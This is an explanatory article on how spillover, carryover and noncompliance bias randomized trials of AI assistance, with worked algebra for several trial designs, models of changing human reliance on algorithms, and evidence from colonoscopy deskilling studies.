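# Spillover and learning contamination in randomized trials of AI assistance

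## How AI use reaches both arms of a trial

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures how much an AI system changes the results of people's work. Researchers randomly assign work to be done with or without access to the system, then compare results such as the share of tumours found or the hours taken to fix a software fault. Work with the AI available is *aided*, work without it is *unaided*, and the two sides of the comparison are the *arms* of the trial. A trial that measures how much access to an AI system improves human performance on a task is also called an *uplift study*. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies, and noted that policymakers increasingly rely on the results for decisions about deployment and governance.

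A randomized trial of an AI assistant needs an unaided arm that shows how people work when they have never had the AI. But people in that arm may have used the AI an hour earlier, or may sit next to someone who has. *Contamination* is any route by which the AI under test affects the unaided arm's results. It can make the AI look better or worse than it is.

### What chance assignment secures

Trials assign AI use at random because people who choose to use AI differ from people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, describes the standard concern that early adopters tend to have more technical skill or motivation than others. A simple comparison of users with non-users would then attribute the effects of that skill and motivation to the AI. With enough participants, random assignment makes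 the two arms alike, on average, in everything that existed before assignment, whether or not anyone measured it. A difference in outcomes too large for chance must then come from the AI.

That reasoning covers only what came before the coin toss. For what happens afterwards, the analysis must also assume that treating one unit (whatever gets its own toss, such as a person or a single task) does not change the outcome of another. Statisticians call this *no interference*, and it is one half of the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. It is usually a safe assumption in a trial of a blood-pressure pill, because one patient's pill does not affect another patient's blood pressure, but it is less safe in a vaccine trial, because vaccinating a child may also protect the neighbours.

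The assumption that a trial's units are separate is doubtful from the start when the treatment is AI assistance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the person who receives the help is often not the person whose outcome is measured. For example, a physician sees the alert, but the trial measures whether the patient recovers. The physician then treats the next patient with the same memory and habits. If the trial randomizes by patient, one physician can treat patients in both arms and carry what they learned from the alerts into the care of control patients.

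In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge decided cases both with and without a risk score meant to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that the odd-numbered cases show how the judge would have decided had the score never existed. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score half the time might ignore it throughout, which would make the aided cases resemble unaided ones. Or the judge might learn patterns from the scored cases and apply them to the others, which would make the unaided cases resemble aided ones. Raji and Liu base this argument on psychology and a mathematical model, so it gives reason to suspect these effects but doesn't prove that they occurred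 with this judge. In either case, the trial would not clearly show how a court would decide if it used the score in every case.

### Ten scans

Suppose a radiologist reads ten chest scans in a morning. Coin tosses assign her software that circles suspicious spots on scans 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and she reads the other five alone. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) examines a similar arrangement. It analyses 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, 159 of whom read some cases with AI and separate cases without it.

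The software was on for scan 1, so she has used it before reading any of her five unaided scans. She reads scan 2 after one aided scan and scan 10 after five. Any effect the software has on her has more time to appear as the morning goes on.

**The radiologist learns from the AI.** On scan 3, the software circles a faint nodule behind the collarbone, a place she tends to skip. On scan 5, which she reads without AI, she looks there and finds another. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this effect with 576 medical trainees learning to judge lung scans at a Chinese teaching hospital. The first experiment randomly assigned trainees to a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, either with or without the AI's markings. Afterwards, on 30 new scans without AI, trainees from the AI workshop classified 71.0% correctly and the others 67.8%, a modest gain with a confidence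 interval from almost zero to about six percentage points. The second experiment is closer to the radiologist's situation, because one group had AI on cases 1 to 15 and none on cases 16 to 30. The earlier help improved that group's unaided work on the later cases.

Learning of this kind affects both arms, because readers also use their own skill when they read scans with AI. Among trainees who had AI during the 30 scans, those from the AI workshop reached 81.3% and the others 75.5%, a bigger gain than in unaided work. Part of that gain probably came from knowing better when to trust the software, since trainees from the AI workshop less often overruled it when it was right.

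**She loses skill, or stops trying.** By scan 8 she has got used to the circles, and without them she searches less patiently. This can happen within a single short session, which lasted about 13 minutes in a study by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One group of online participants had a chatbot for a series of fraction problems, then lost it without warning before three more. A control group worked without AI throughout. The former AI users solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the controls.

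The first experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues dropped participants who solved fewer than three practice problems. Weak participants could reach three with a chatbot, while weak controls could not. A second experiment screened everyone on a test before the AI appeared, and its smaller gap is more trustworthy: former AI users solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for controls. A trial that used the former AI users' last three problems to measure unaided performance would still have put it six points too low, and so overestimated the benefit of AI. Professionals may be affected too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which experienced endoscopists' unaided detection fell after their clinics introduced AI, although the study was a before-and-after comparison without randomization.

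The loss of skill appears first in unaided work. It can also affect aided work if readers no longer catch the software's mistakes.

So earlier AI use raised unaided performance in one set of experiments and lowered it in the other. He and colleagues think the difference depends on what the tool provides. Their software showed trainees where the nodule was and which features mattered, but left the diagnosis to them. The chatbot in the fractions experiment already had the solutions, and participants could get one by typing "answer?". In that experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, however, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. A trial designer cannot assume that earlier AI use will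 raise unaided performance, or that it will lower it, without knowing how people used the AI.

**She gets better or worse at using the software.** She may grow wary after it circles an ordinary rib on scan 4, and barely glance at the circles by scan 9. Or the circles may prove right every time, and she stops checking them. Raji and Liu model several such shifts in a judge, who becomes more willing to follow a score the more often it appears, and less willing after visible errors or after many high-risk scores, because a court can act on only so many of those.

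This route affects only the aided arm, because her unaided scans have no circles to trust or distrust. It is a form of *carryover*, the effect of a person's earlier AI use on that person's later work, aided or unaided, but it is not contamination in the sense above. It still distorts the comparison, because before scan 9 she has practiced on four aided scans, and she would have practiced on eight if the hospital had switched the software on permanently.

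**She tells her colleagues.** Over lunch she mentions the collarbone to a colleague in the same trial, who checks for it that afternoon on scans without AI. This is *spillover between people*, in which one participant's AI use changes another's work. Advice about when to ignore the circles may also change how the colleague reads scans with AI. Office workers describe such exchanges in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of how people learn to use generative AI at work. Some showed colleagues the tools they had found, and in some teams who was using AI for what came up naturally at weekly meetings. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried most about classrooms, laboratories, workplaces and training programmes, where participants see each other all the time. Spillover can also happen without conversation. Wang and Baiocchi note that if an algorithm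 leads physicians to order more tests or fill more intensive-care beds, fewer remain for other physicians' patients.

Spillover does not always occur. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare trial in which some patients had access to a chatbot to prepare for a visit. It found no difference in how patients without access were treated, whether or not their physician had also seen AI-prepared patients. Conversations among physicians could have hidden a difference by changing how the comparison physicians practiced too, but their prescribing stayed stable over time, which is evidence against this. The physicians encountered the AI only through what patients brought to the visit, so the result is weaker evidence about physicians who use a system themselves.

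**She uses AI when told not to.** Scan 6 is assigned to be read without AI, but it is hard, so she asks the chatbot on her phone. This is *noncompliance*, participants not following their assignment, and here it puts AI directly into the unaided arm. Paskov and colleagues use the word "contamination" only for this case. One of their interviewees expected cheating to matter much more in trials of language models than in drug trials, where control patients usually cannot get the drug. Noncompliance can also remove AI from the aided arm. If she finds the circles distracting and switches them off for scan 7, she reads a scan assigned to that arm without AI.

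At the end of the morning the trial records, say, four correct readings out of five in each arm. The software may be worthless, or it may have taught her enough by scan 5 that she no longer needed it. She may also have ignored it from scan 4 on, or had the phone out. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the difference between the arms alone, which is why Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of AI into four parts that a trial can estimate separately.

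### The main designs

The possible routes depend a good deal on what is randomized. The radiologist was in a trial with *task-level randomization*, in which each task or patient is randomly assigned to be handled with or without AI, and the same person does both. Under *person-level randomization*, each participant works either always with AI or always without it, as in the comparison of a trainee who always has AI with one who never does.

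A *crossover trial* gives each participant a period with AI and a period without, in random order. Researchers usually separate the periods with a *washout*, a gap meant to let the effect of the first period fade. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 68 people enrolled, half to start with AI and half without, and were to switch after 28 days. Seventeen did not return for the second session, and a statistical test detected no carryover from the first session among the 51 who did.

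*Cluster randomization* randomly assigns whole groups, such as wards, schools or software teams, so that people who talk to each other are in the same arm. In one variant, the *stepped wedge*, every group starts without AI and the groups switch to it one after another at randomly assigned times.

### A review of 274 trials

Wang and Baiocchi counted how often researchers look for these kinds of contamination. They used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to search for randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. The search returned 5,000 sources, and Elicit's screening narrowed these to 289 papers. Wang then reviewed the papers by hand and excluded 43, leaving 246 papers with 274 trials.

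When checking by hand, Wang corrected Elicit's classification of the trial design 95 times and its judgement of whether a trial had dealt with repeated exposure 36 times. Nobody did a comparable check of the papers that Elicit had screened out, so the count may miss trials. The count also leaves out trials of essays, artwork and other open-ended work, because the review included only trials in which people made a yes-or-no decision or gave a numerical judgement.

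| What chance assigned | Trials | Share | How the trials arranged the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 189 | 69.0% | 124 kept each person in one arm; 65 were crossovers |
| Tasks | 52 | 19.0% | 46 mixed aided and unaided tasks; 6 alternated in blocks, such as days |
| Groups of people | 11 | 4.0% | 8 kept each group in one arm; 2 were stepped wedges; 1 was a crossover |
| Nothing | 21 | 7.7% | Each person did a task unaided, then repeated it with AI |
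| Not stated | 1 | 0.4% | |

In 138 trials, about half, the same person worked both with and without AI. These include the person-level crossovers, the task-level trials and the 21 trials that repeated each task. Participants in those 21 trials always attempted each task without AI first, but if they completed both attempts at one task before starting the next, they had already used AI by their unaided attempt at the second task.

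The median trial had 89 participants, each making 28 decisions. All 274 trials exposed at least some participants to the algorithm more than once, yet only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the assistance changed with repeated use or lingered after the assistance ended. Wang and Baiocchi did not count trials that made only the routine statistical adjustment for similarity among one person's answers. That adjustment corrects the margin of error but does not remove carryover.

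The other 223 trials may still be valid. In the 124 that kept each person in one arm, nobody in the unaided arm had used the AI earlier in the trial unless they broke the rules, though most of these trials did not examine whether aided work got better or worse with practice. Task-level trials are a greater concern because they alternate aided and unaided work by the same person and usually give that person more time to change. They had medians of 27.5 participants and about 51 decisions per participant, compared with 100.5 participants and 25 decisions per participant in trials that randomized people.

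## Choosing the effect to measure and calculating the bias

When using an AI system changes the people who use it, "the effect of the AI" can mean several things. A hospital deciding whether to buy scan-reading software needs a different estimate from a hospital that has had the software for two years and wants to know what an outage would do. A trial that estimates one of these effects accurately may be far off on the other. A designer therefore has to choose the effect first, and can then calculate the bias of a given design with fairly simple algebra.

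### Four effects

The radiologist could read her tenth scan of the morning under four conditions. She could have the software for none of the ten scans, for only the tenth, for all ten, or for only the first nine.

Wang and Baiocchi define their four effects as differences between the average results in these four situations. Y(earlier, now) is the average result across everyone in the trial, where each entry is 1 for work with AI and 0 for work without it. For example, Y(0,1) is the average result when people use AI for the first time.

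| Effect | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | AI on every task so far, against AI on none |
| Immediate, δ | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | First use of AI, against never using it |
| Habituation, Δ | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | Aided work after long use, against aided work on first use |
| Skilling, λ | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | Unaided work after long use, against unaided work by people who never had AI |

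Suppose radiologists who have never had the software read 60% of scans correctly. They reach 70% the first time they use it and 75% after long use, and if they then lose it they read 65% correctly. In percentage points, the immediate effect δ is 10, the habituation effect Δ is 5, the global effect τ is 15 and the skilling effect λ is 5. τ always equals δ + Δ because Y(0,1) cancels out. The skilling effect, which is not part of this sum, concerns unaided work by people who have used AI. This happens all the time in a trial that mixes aided and unaided work, but not in a hospital that always has the software or one that never does.

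A hospital deciding whether to switch the software on for every scan needs τ, which Wang and Baiocchi say is often the implicit target of trials in this field. The immediate effect matters for people who will use the AI once or rarely, such as a doctor covering a single weekend, and for predicting results on the first day after launch. The habituation effect shows whether the first day's result will last, which helps the hospital decide whether to pay for training.

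λ is the relevant effect for loss of access, but an outage involves two comparisons. When the software fails, results fall by τ − λ, from Y(1,1) to Y(1,0). In the example, they fall 10 points, from 75% to 65%, which is still 5 points higher than if the hospital had never bought the software. If τ were instead 3 points and λ were −6, the outage would lower results by 9 points, leaving them 6 points below what they would have been without the purchase.

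Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative λ as "deskilling" and a positive one as "upskilling", but λ includes any change in unaided work that earlier AI use causes. For example, the people who lost their chatbot in the fractions experiments may have tried less hard without having forgotten anything.

All four effects can also change as the trial goes on, so Wang and Baiocchi attach a task number t to each. On the first task Δ and λ are zero, since nobody has a history yet. If the global effect has grown by task t, the growth has two possible sources:

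τ_t − τ_1 = (δ_t − δ_1) + Δ_t

The last term comes from using the AI. The bracket is the change in the AI's effect on a first-time user. That effect can change for reasons other than using the AI, such as staff gaining experience, a different mix of patients, or a bed shortage that prevents physicians from acting on good advice. A benefit that rises during a trial therefore doesn't prove that people are learning to use the tool.

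### When the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs

If a trial reports only τ = 2, the tool may have given a steady 2-point benefit from the start, or a 10-point benefit on first use that has since shrunk by 8 points. The hospital should respond differently in these two cases, and it needs δ and Δ to tell them apart.

If δ is negative and Δ positive, the AI makes people perform worse at first, and repeated use offsets some or all of that loss. With δ = −4 and Δ = 7, the AI ends up helping by 3 points, but it would probably be rejected after a trial with only a few tasks per person. Wang and Baiocchi call this early stretch a "burn-in" period. They suggest having people get through it on practice cases before real patients are involved, or redesigning the interface to make it easier to learn.

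If δ is positive and Δ is negative, the AI helps at first, but the benefit fades. With δ = 6 and Δ = −8, a tool that looks good in its first week does harm by the end. This can happen because users begin to accept every recommendation without checking it, or because they become annoyed and begin to ignore even the correct ones. Wang and Baiocchi propose addressing both problems with regular retraining, or by showing advice only on the cases where it is most likely to help.

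The signs cannot show which habit is responsible, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Researchers can also use the trial's own data if the software silently records what it would have recommended on unaided tasks. They can then count how often people agree with those recommendations in each arm. If results fall while agreement rises, that suggests over-reliance. If both fall, that suggests people are ignoring the tool.

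### The bias of task-level randomization

In a task-level trial, almost nobody is in any of the four situations that define the effects. A radiologist who reaches scan 10 has usually had the software on some earlier scans and not on others, so we need an assumption about how a partial history affects her work. The simplest is that each effect is linear in the share of earlier tasks done with AI. If she had AI on half of them, she shows half of the habituation effect in her aided work and half of the skilling effect in her unaided work.

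Let *a* be the average result of people who have never had AI, and let *p* be the share of tasks that the trial assigns to AI. Because a separate coin toss decides each task, aided and unaided tasks follow the same kind of history on average, one in which a share *p* of earlier tasks had AI. So:

Aided work averages a + δ + pΔ.

Unaided work averages a + pλ.

The trial measures the difference, δ + p(Δ − λ).

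To find the error as an estimate of the global effect, subtract τ, which is δ + Δ:

error = −(1 − p)Δ − pλ

The aided arm has had only a share *p* of the exposure that full deployment would bring, so the result lacks (1 − p) of the habituation effect. The unaided arm should have had no exposure but has had the same share *p*, so its outcome includes an extra pλ, and only this second term is contamination.

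Here are three invented cases with *a* = 60% and AI on half the tasks. All effects are in percentage points.

| Case | δ | Δ | λ | Aided average | Unaided average | Trial measures | True τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | 3 | 0 | −6 | 63% | 57% | 6 | 3 |
| Learning | 3 | 0 | +6 | 63% | 63% | 0 | 3 |
| Equal learning in both arms | 10 | 5 | 5 | 72.5% | 62.5% | 10 | 15 |

In the skill-loss case, the AI adds 3 points to aided work, but the trial's estimate is 6 because the people in the comparison have become worse at working alone. The 6-point loss of skill is hypothetical, but it is about as large as the fall in unaided detection in a Polish colonoscopy study. The contamination makes a harmful side effect look like a benefit, because the AI appears better as people lose more skill.

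The learning case has the same τ, but the trial's estimate is zero. This case is extreme because it implies that experienced users read 66% of scans correctly alone and only 63% with the software. That could happen if people learn from the software but still defer to it when it is on. In a milder version, λ = 3, so experienced users do equally well with and without the software. The trial's estimate is then 1.5 points, half the true effect.

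If both arms learn equally, the learning cancels out of the comparison and the trial estimates an effect of 10 points. That is the correct value for the immediate effect, δ, but it is 5 points less than the 15-point improvement that full deployment would bring.

Recruiting more participants narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce any of these errors. Changing *p* helps only a little, because it trades one error for the other. As *p* approaches 1, the error as an estimate of τ approaches −λ, and as *p* approaches 0, it approaches −Δ. In the skill-loss case, the estimate would be 3.6 points with AI on 10% of tasks and 8.4 with AI on 90%. The two errors cancel only when (1 − p)Δ equals −pλ. When *p* is one half, this requires aided work to improve with use by exactly as much as unaided work declines, which no designer can count on.

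*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) uses the same algebra for interference in general. It writes a unit's result as α + βz + γe + θze, where *z* is the unit's own treatment and *e* is its exposure to other units' treatment. For AI assistance, the unit is a task, and the exposure comes from the same person's earlier tasks. Then β is the immediate effect, γ the skilling effect, γ + θ the habituation effect and β + γ + θ the global effect. The interaction θ equals Δ − λ, so the task-level trial measures β + pθ. This equals the immediate effect at any *p* if θ is zero, meaning that earlier AI use changes aided and unaided work equally.

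Karwa and colleagues also separate effects that compare two fixed situations, such as τ, from effects that average over a particular way of assigning the treatment. The task-level trial estimates the second kind. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) calls a quantity of this type the "expected average treatment effect", which equals the ordinary average effect when units do not affect one another. So δ + p(Δ − λ) is the right answer to the narrower question of how much AI changes the result of the current task for people who have it on a share *p* of their tasks.

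Buyers are rarely asking that question. A clinic might have the software in one of its two examination rooms, staff who move between the rooms, and the same numbers as the skill-loss case. Patients in the AI room would get results 6 points better than patients next door, as the trial reported. But the clinic's overall average would be 60%, halfway between 63% and 57%, the same as before it bought the software.

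An analyst can't realistically avoid the straight-line assumption by using only people who happened to have AI on every task or on none, because such people are too rare. If a fair coin decides whether each scan is aided, the chance of ten aided scans in a row is 1 in 1,024. For 28 decisions per person, the median in the trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the chance of having AI on all of them is about 1 in 268 million. Karwa and colleagues prove more generally that when treatment is assigned without regard to who or what affects whom, estimating a fixed comparison such as τ without a model of the outcomes can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of units that influence each result. Estimating τ from a task-level trial therefore requires some assumption about how partial exposure works.

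### Crossovers and person-level trials

For a two-period crossover with equal groups, we for now treat each period as a single task. We write π for any change between the periods that affects everyone, such as practice or tiredness.

| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | a + δ | a + λ + π |
| AI second | a | a + δ + π |

In the crossover, aided work averages a + δ + π/2 and unaided work averages a + λ/2 + π/2. The difference is δ − λ/2, so it estimates the immediate effect, δ, with a bias of −λ/2. The change between periods cancels because equal numbers of people took each order, but the carryover remains because only the group that had AI first brings AI experience into its unaided period. In the skill-loss case, the crossover gives 6 points where δ is 3. In the learning case it gives 0, and with equal learning it gives 7.5 where δ is 10.

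If the periods are long enough for people to get used to the AI, the trial measures something closer to the global effect over one period, still minus half of whatever carries over. A washout reduces this error only as much as the carried-over effect fades during the gap. The radiologist may stop waiting for the circles within a week, but she may never forget that the collarbone can hide nodules. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, advise against crossovers for treatments that, like a vaccine, change people permanently, which learning can also do.

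A worked example in the same article shows how easily carryover can go undetected. Ten imaginary patients receive treatments A and B, five in each order. The difference between A and B averages 9.6 in those who had A first and 7.8 in those who had it second. Assuming no carryover and no change between periods, Li and colleagues combine these into an effect of 8.7, with a confidence interval from 7.2 to 10.2. In the symbols above, with A in place of AI, 9.6 is δ − λ − π and 7.8 is δ + π. If there is no carryover, δ is 8.7 and π is −0.9. If nothing changed between the periods, δ is 7.8 and λ is −1.8. Both interpretations fit the two differences exactly, and the confidence interval does not account for the uncertainty about which is correct. Of the 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 reported a washout and only 14 tried to deal with carryover in the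 analysis.

Person-level randomization avoids all this if everyone follows their assignment and nobody passes on what they learn. The difference between the arms is then τ for a trial of that length. The design's weak point is noncompliance. Suppose a share *c* of the control group uses the AI throughout and gains as much from it as the aided arm does. The control group then averages a + cτ and the aided arm averages a + τ, so the trial measures (1 − c)τ. If τ is 15 and a fifth of the controls use AI, the trial measures 12.

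Medical statisticians call this shrinkage dilution. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that dilution is unsurprising, because people in a control group learn of the treatment's possible benefits when they are told about the trial and may then seek it out. The shrinkage is larger if the controls who seek out the AI are those who benefit most from it.

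The formula (1 − c)τ holds only if the controls who use AI use it for every task. Suppose instead that every control uses it for a fifth of their tasks. The AI improves their work on those tasks, but the habit of using it may make them worse at the rest. With the numbers from the skill-loss case, the tasks done with AI raise the control group's average by 0.6 points. The other four fifths lose 1.2 points each, which lowers the average by 0.96. The controls therefore score 0.36 points lower than if they had not used AI, and the trial's estimate is 3.36 points when τ is 3. So noncompliance usually makes an AI look less useful, but it can also make it look more useful.

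### Assumptions, and where the straight line fails

These calculations assume that one participant's AI use does not affect another's work, that the AI stays the same during the trial, and that people respond only to the tasks they have already done, not to what they expect later. A general trend, such as everybody improving with practice, does not bias the estimate in a task-level trial, because aided and unaided tasks are spread evenly over time.

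Wang and Baiocchi make the same assumptions, and also assume that the AI changes the patient's outcome only through the physician's decision. Their framework is for an algorithm that gives one recommendation per decision. A language model writes long answers that depend on the prompt, and it may adapt to its user. They think the ideas still apply to language models, but leave the case of a person and an AI changing together to future work.

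The straight line is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Skill may disappear after a handful of aided scans. If so, nearly all the unaided work in the trial is done with the full loss of skill, and the skill-loss case gives 9 points instead of 6. Or skill may fade only in people who have AI on almost every scan. If so, a trial with AI on half the scans causes no loss and gives the correct result of 3. The four effects and *p* are the same in both versions, but the first result is three times the second.

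The order of tasks can matter too. Suppose people are affected only by the task just before the current one, and the trial strictly alternates aided and unaided tasks instead of assigning them by coin toss. Every unaided task then follows an aided one and vice versa, so the trial measures δ − λ, which is again 9 points in the skill-loss case.

Results measured as percentages also have a ceiling. A radiologist who reads 90% of scans correctly cannot gain 8 percentage points from first use and another 8 from habit.

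Wang and Baiocchi prove, without assuming linearity, that a task-level trial with two or more tasks per person underestimates τ if every additional aided task strictly improves a person's results, and overestimates τ if every additional aided task makes results worse. The proof does not cover people who improve with the AI while losing skill without it, for whom the two errors have opposite signs.

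### Three models of changing reliance

To see how particular habits affect a trial, Wang and Baiocchi model a person who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. The algorithm is right with probability μ. The person agrees with it at some base rate when working alone, and more often when the recommendation is on the screen. The size of this increase changes with experience. Because the base rate stays constant, λ is zero and the long-run error of a task-level trial is −(1 − p)Δ.

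In the model of growing *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, each aided decision makes the person more likely to agree next time, whether or not the algorithm is right. Let β be the total rise in agreement after long use. The long-run error is then

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

The factor 2μ − 1 converts agreement into correct decisions. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time, 100 extra agreements turn 80 wrong decisions into right ones and 20 right decisions into wrong ones, a net gain of 60.

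Suppose showing the recommendation immediately raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and long use adds another 20. With μ = 0.8, the immediate effect is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points of accuracy and the habituation effect is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, so τ is 18. A long trial with AI on half the decisions measures 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12 points. The error is 12 − 18 = −6 points, which matches the formula's −0.5 × 0.6 × 20.

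Most trials are too short to reach the long run. Wang and Baiocchi let the influence of past exposure build up gradually, at a speed set by a parameter ρ between 0 and 1. For a trial of T decisions, the formula above is multiplied by

1 − (1 − ρ^T) / (T(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9 and the median trial's 28 decisions, this factor is about 0.66. The trial's estimate is then 10.0 points, while the true global effect averages 13.9 points over the 28 decisions and reaches 17.3 by the last one. A short trial therefore has a smaller error in estimating the effect during the trial but a larger error in estimating the effect afterwards, which is what a hospital is paying for.

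Blind agreement raises accuracy in this model because the decision-makers agree with the algorithm equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. A good radiologist, by contrast, disagrees mostly when the software is wrong. If she stopped checking, her accuracy would fall, Δ would be negative, and the trial would overestimate the software's benefit.

In the *alert fatigue* model, people follow the algorithm less each time they see it make a mistake. This requires feedback quick enough that they learn of the mistake before their next decision. The long-run error is −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β, where β is now negative, so the trial overestimates τ. With μ at 0.8 and β at −20 points, the overestimate is only 1.2 points. Among algorithms that do better than chance, the error is largest when μ is 0.75. It shrinks as μ approaches 1 because users see few mistakes, and as μ approaches 0.5 because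 ignoring an algorithm that is barely better than chance does little harm.

*Calibrated reliance* is the most encouraging of the three models, but it produces the largest error. People learn to agree with the algorithm more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The long-run error is −(1 − p)β, regardless of the algorithm's accuracy. With β again at 20 points and AI on half the decisions, the trial underestimates the benefit by 10 points.

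Wang and Baiocchi call these models stylized. Setting λ to zero leaves out contamination, so the errors come entirely from an aided arm that has had too little practice. This is partly why they propose a different design, the stepped double wedge, in which people start and stop using AI at staggered times.

### The assignment scheme as part of the treatment

So far, we have assumed that the designer picks *p* and participants do not notice it. In Raji and Liu's models, participants respond to *p*, so judges' willingness to follow a risk score depends partly on the experiment.

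In one example, two identical judges share the cases equally. A judge's *responsiveness* is the probability that she follows the score's recommendation when she would have decided otherwise on her own. It starts at *b* and rises by *k* times the share of her cases so far that came with a score. The quantity *g* is how much more often the score recommends a decision, such as cash bail, than the judges would choose it on their own. If each judge sees scores in half of her cases, the trial measures g(b + k/2). If one judge sees scores in every case and the other in none, as in person-level randomization, the trial measures g(b + k), a difference of gk/2.

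If *g* is 20 percentage points, *b* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.4, applying the same score to the same number of cases raises the use of cash bail by 10 points in the first trial and 14 in the second. This is the task-level formula with Δ = gk, λ = 0 and *p* = 0.5.

The bias reverses direction if judges follow the score less after many high-risk results or visible mistakes, and the case-by-case trial then overestimates the effect of full deployment. The designer also influences these responses by setting the cut-off for "high risk" and choosing which model to test.

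Raji and Liu also consider a threshold, in which case the straight-line relationship no longer holds. Suppose a judge follows the score only if she sees it in more than 60% of her cases. In a trial that shows it in half of them, she soon ignores it, and the measured effect is close to zero. Under full deployment she would follow it every time, and cash bail would rise by the whole 20 points.

To illustrate how large the problem could be, Raji and Liu reassigned the real case records from the Dane County trial to simulated judges who behaved as the models describe. Giving one judge all the cases with scores, instead of dividing them equally, changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Changes in the correctness of decisions were typically about a tenth as large as changes in the decisions themselves. The simulated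 judges were built to respond to exposure, so these figures show what would follow if the models were true and are not evidence that real judges behave this way.

The original analysis of the Dane County trial tested for influence between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected influence that depends on the share of cases with a score, because it reshuffled which cases had one but kept the share at one half. The test could pick up an effect of the order of cases, but it would have missed a judge who had settled into ignoring the score halfway through the first month. Wang and Baiocchi add that the researchers who ran the test acknowledged it might have been too weak to find an effect.

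If participants know the scheme in advance, it can affect their behavior from the first task. A judge who hears on the first day that scores will come with every second case may decide to ignore them, and her first aided decision would then differ from what it would have been under full deployment. This violates the assumption that people respond only to past tasks, and it would distort the estimate of the immediate effect even on the first task, where the formulas above give no bias.

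Raji and Liu call for more work on trials that randomize at two levels, and economists already run trials in which the treated share differs from place to place. Varying the share of tasks done with AI would make it possible to estimate all four unknowns, *a*, δ, λ and Δ. A trial with a single value of *p* cannot do this because it yields only two averages. Suppose some participants have AI on 20% of tasks and others on 80%, with the numbers from the skill-loss case. Unaided work then averages 58.8% in the first group and 55.2% in the second. Dividing the difference of −3.6 points by the difference in shares, 0.6, gives λ = −6. The same division for aided work gives Δ, and extending both lines back to a share of zero gives *a* and δ. The calculation still assumes that the straight line continues below 20% and above 80%, so it would fail for a judge with a threshold at 90%.

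## Evidence from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera into the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can become cancerous, so the endoscopist removes them. *Computer-aided detection* (CADe) software analyses the video live and draws a box around possible polyps. Endoscopists usually judge their work by the *adenoma detection rate* (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A higher ADR is associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

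Many randomized trials have found that computer-aided detection (CADe) raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR). A meta-analysis of 20 of them found an average gain of 8.1 percentage points. In 2025, a group of researchers suggested that part of this gain came from contamination, because the endoscopists in the unaided arms had become worse at working without CADe.

### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) uses records from four Polish centres that had joined ACCEPT, a randomized trial of computer-aided detection (CADe) in cancer screening. The centres installed the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, whether a patient got AI depended on the date of the examination, because the processor turned on automatically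 for some days and off for others. The study covers patients outside the screening programme, who came because of symptoms or for follow-up and were subject to the same schedule.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared their unaided work in the three months or so before the software arrived and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

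| Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| Aided, after AI arrived | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole fall, this is Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect λ, measured while endoscopists had AI for about half of their patients.

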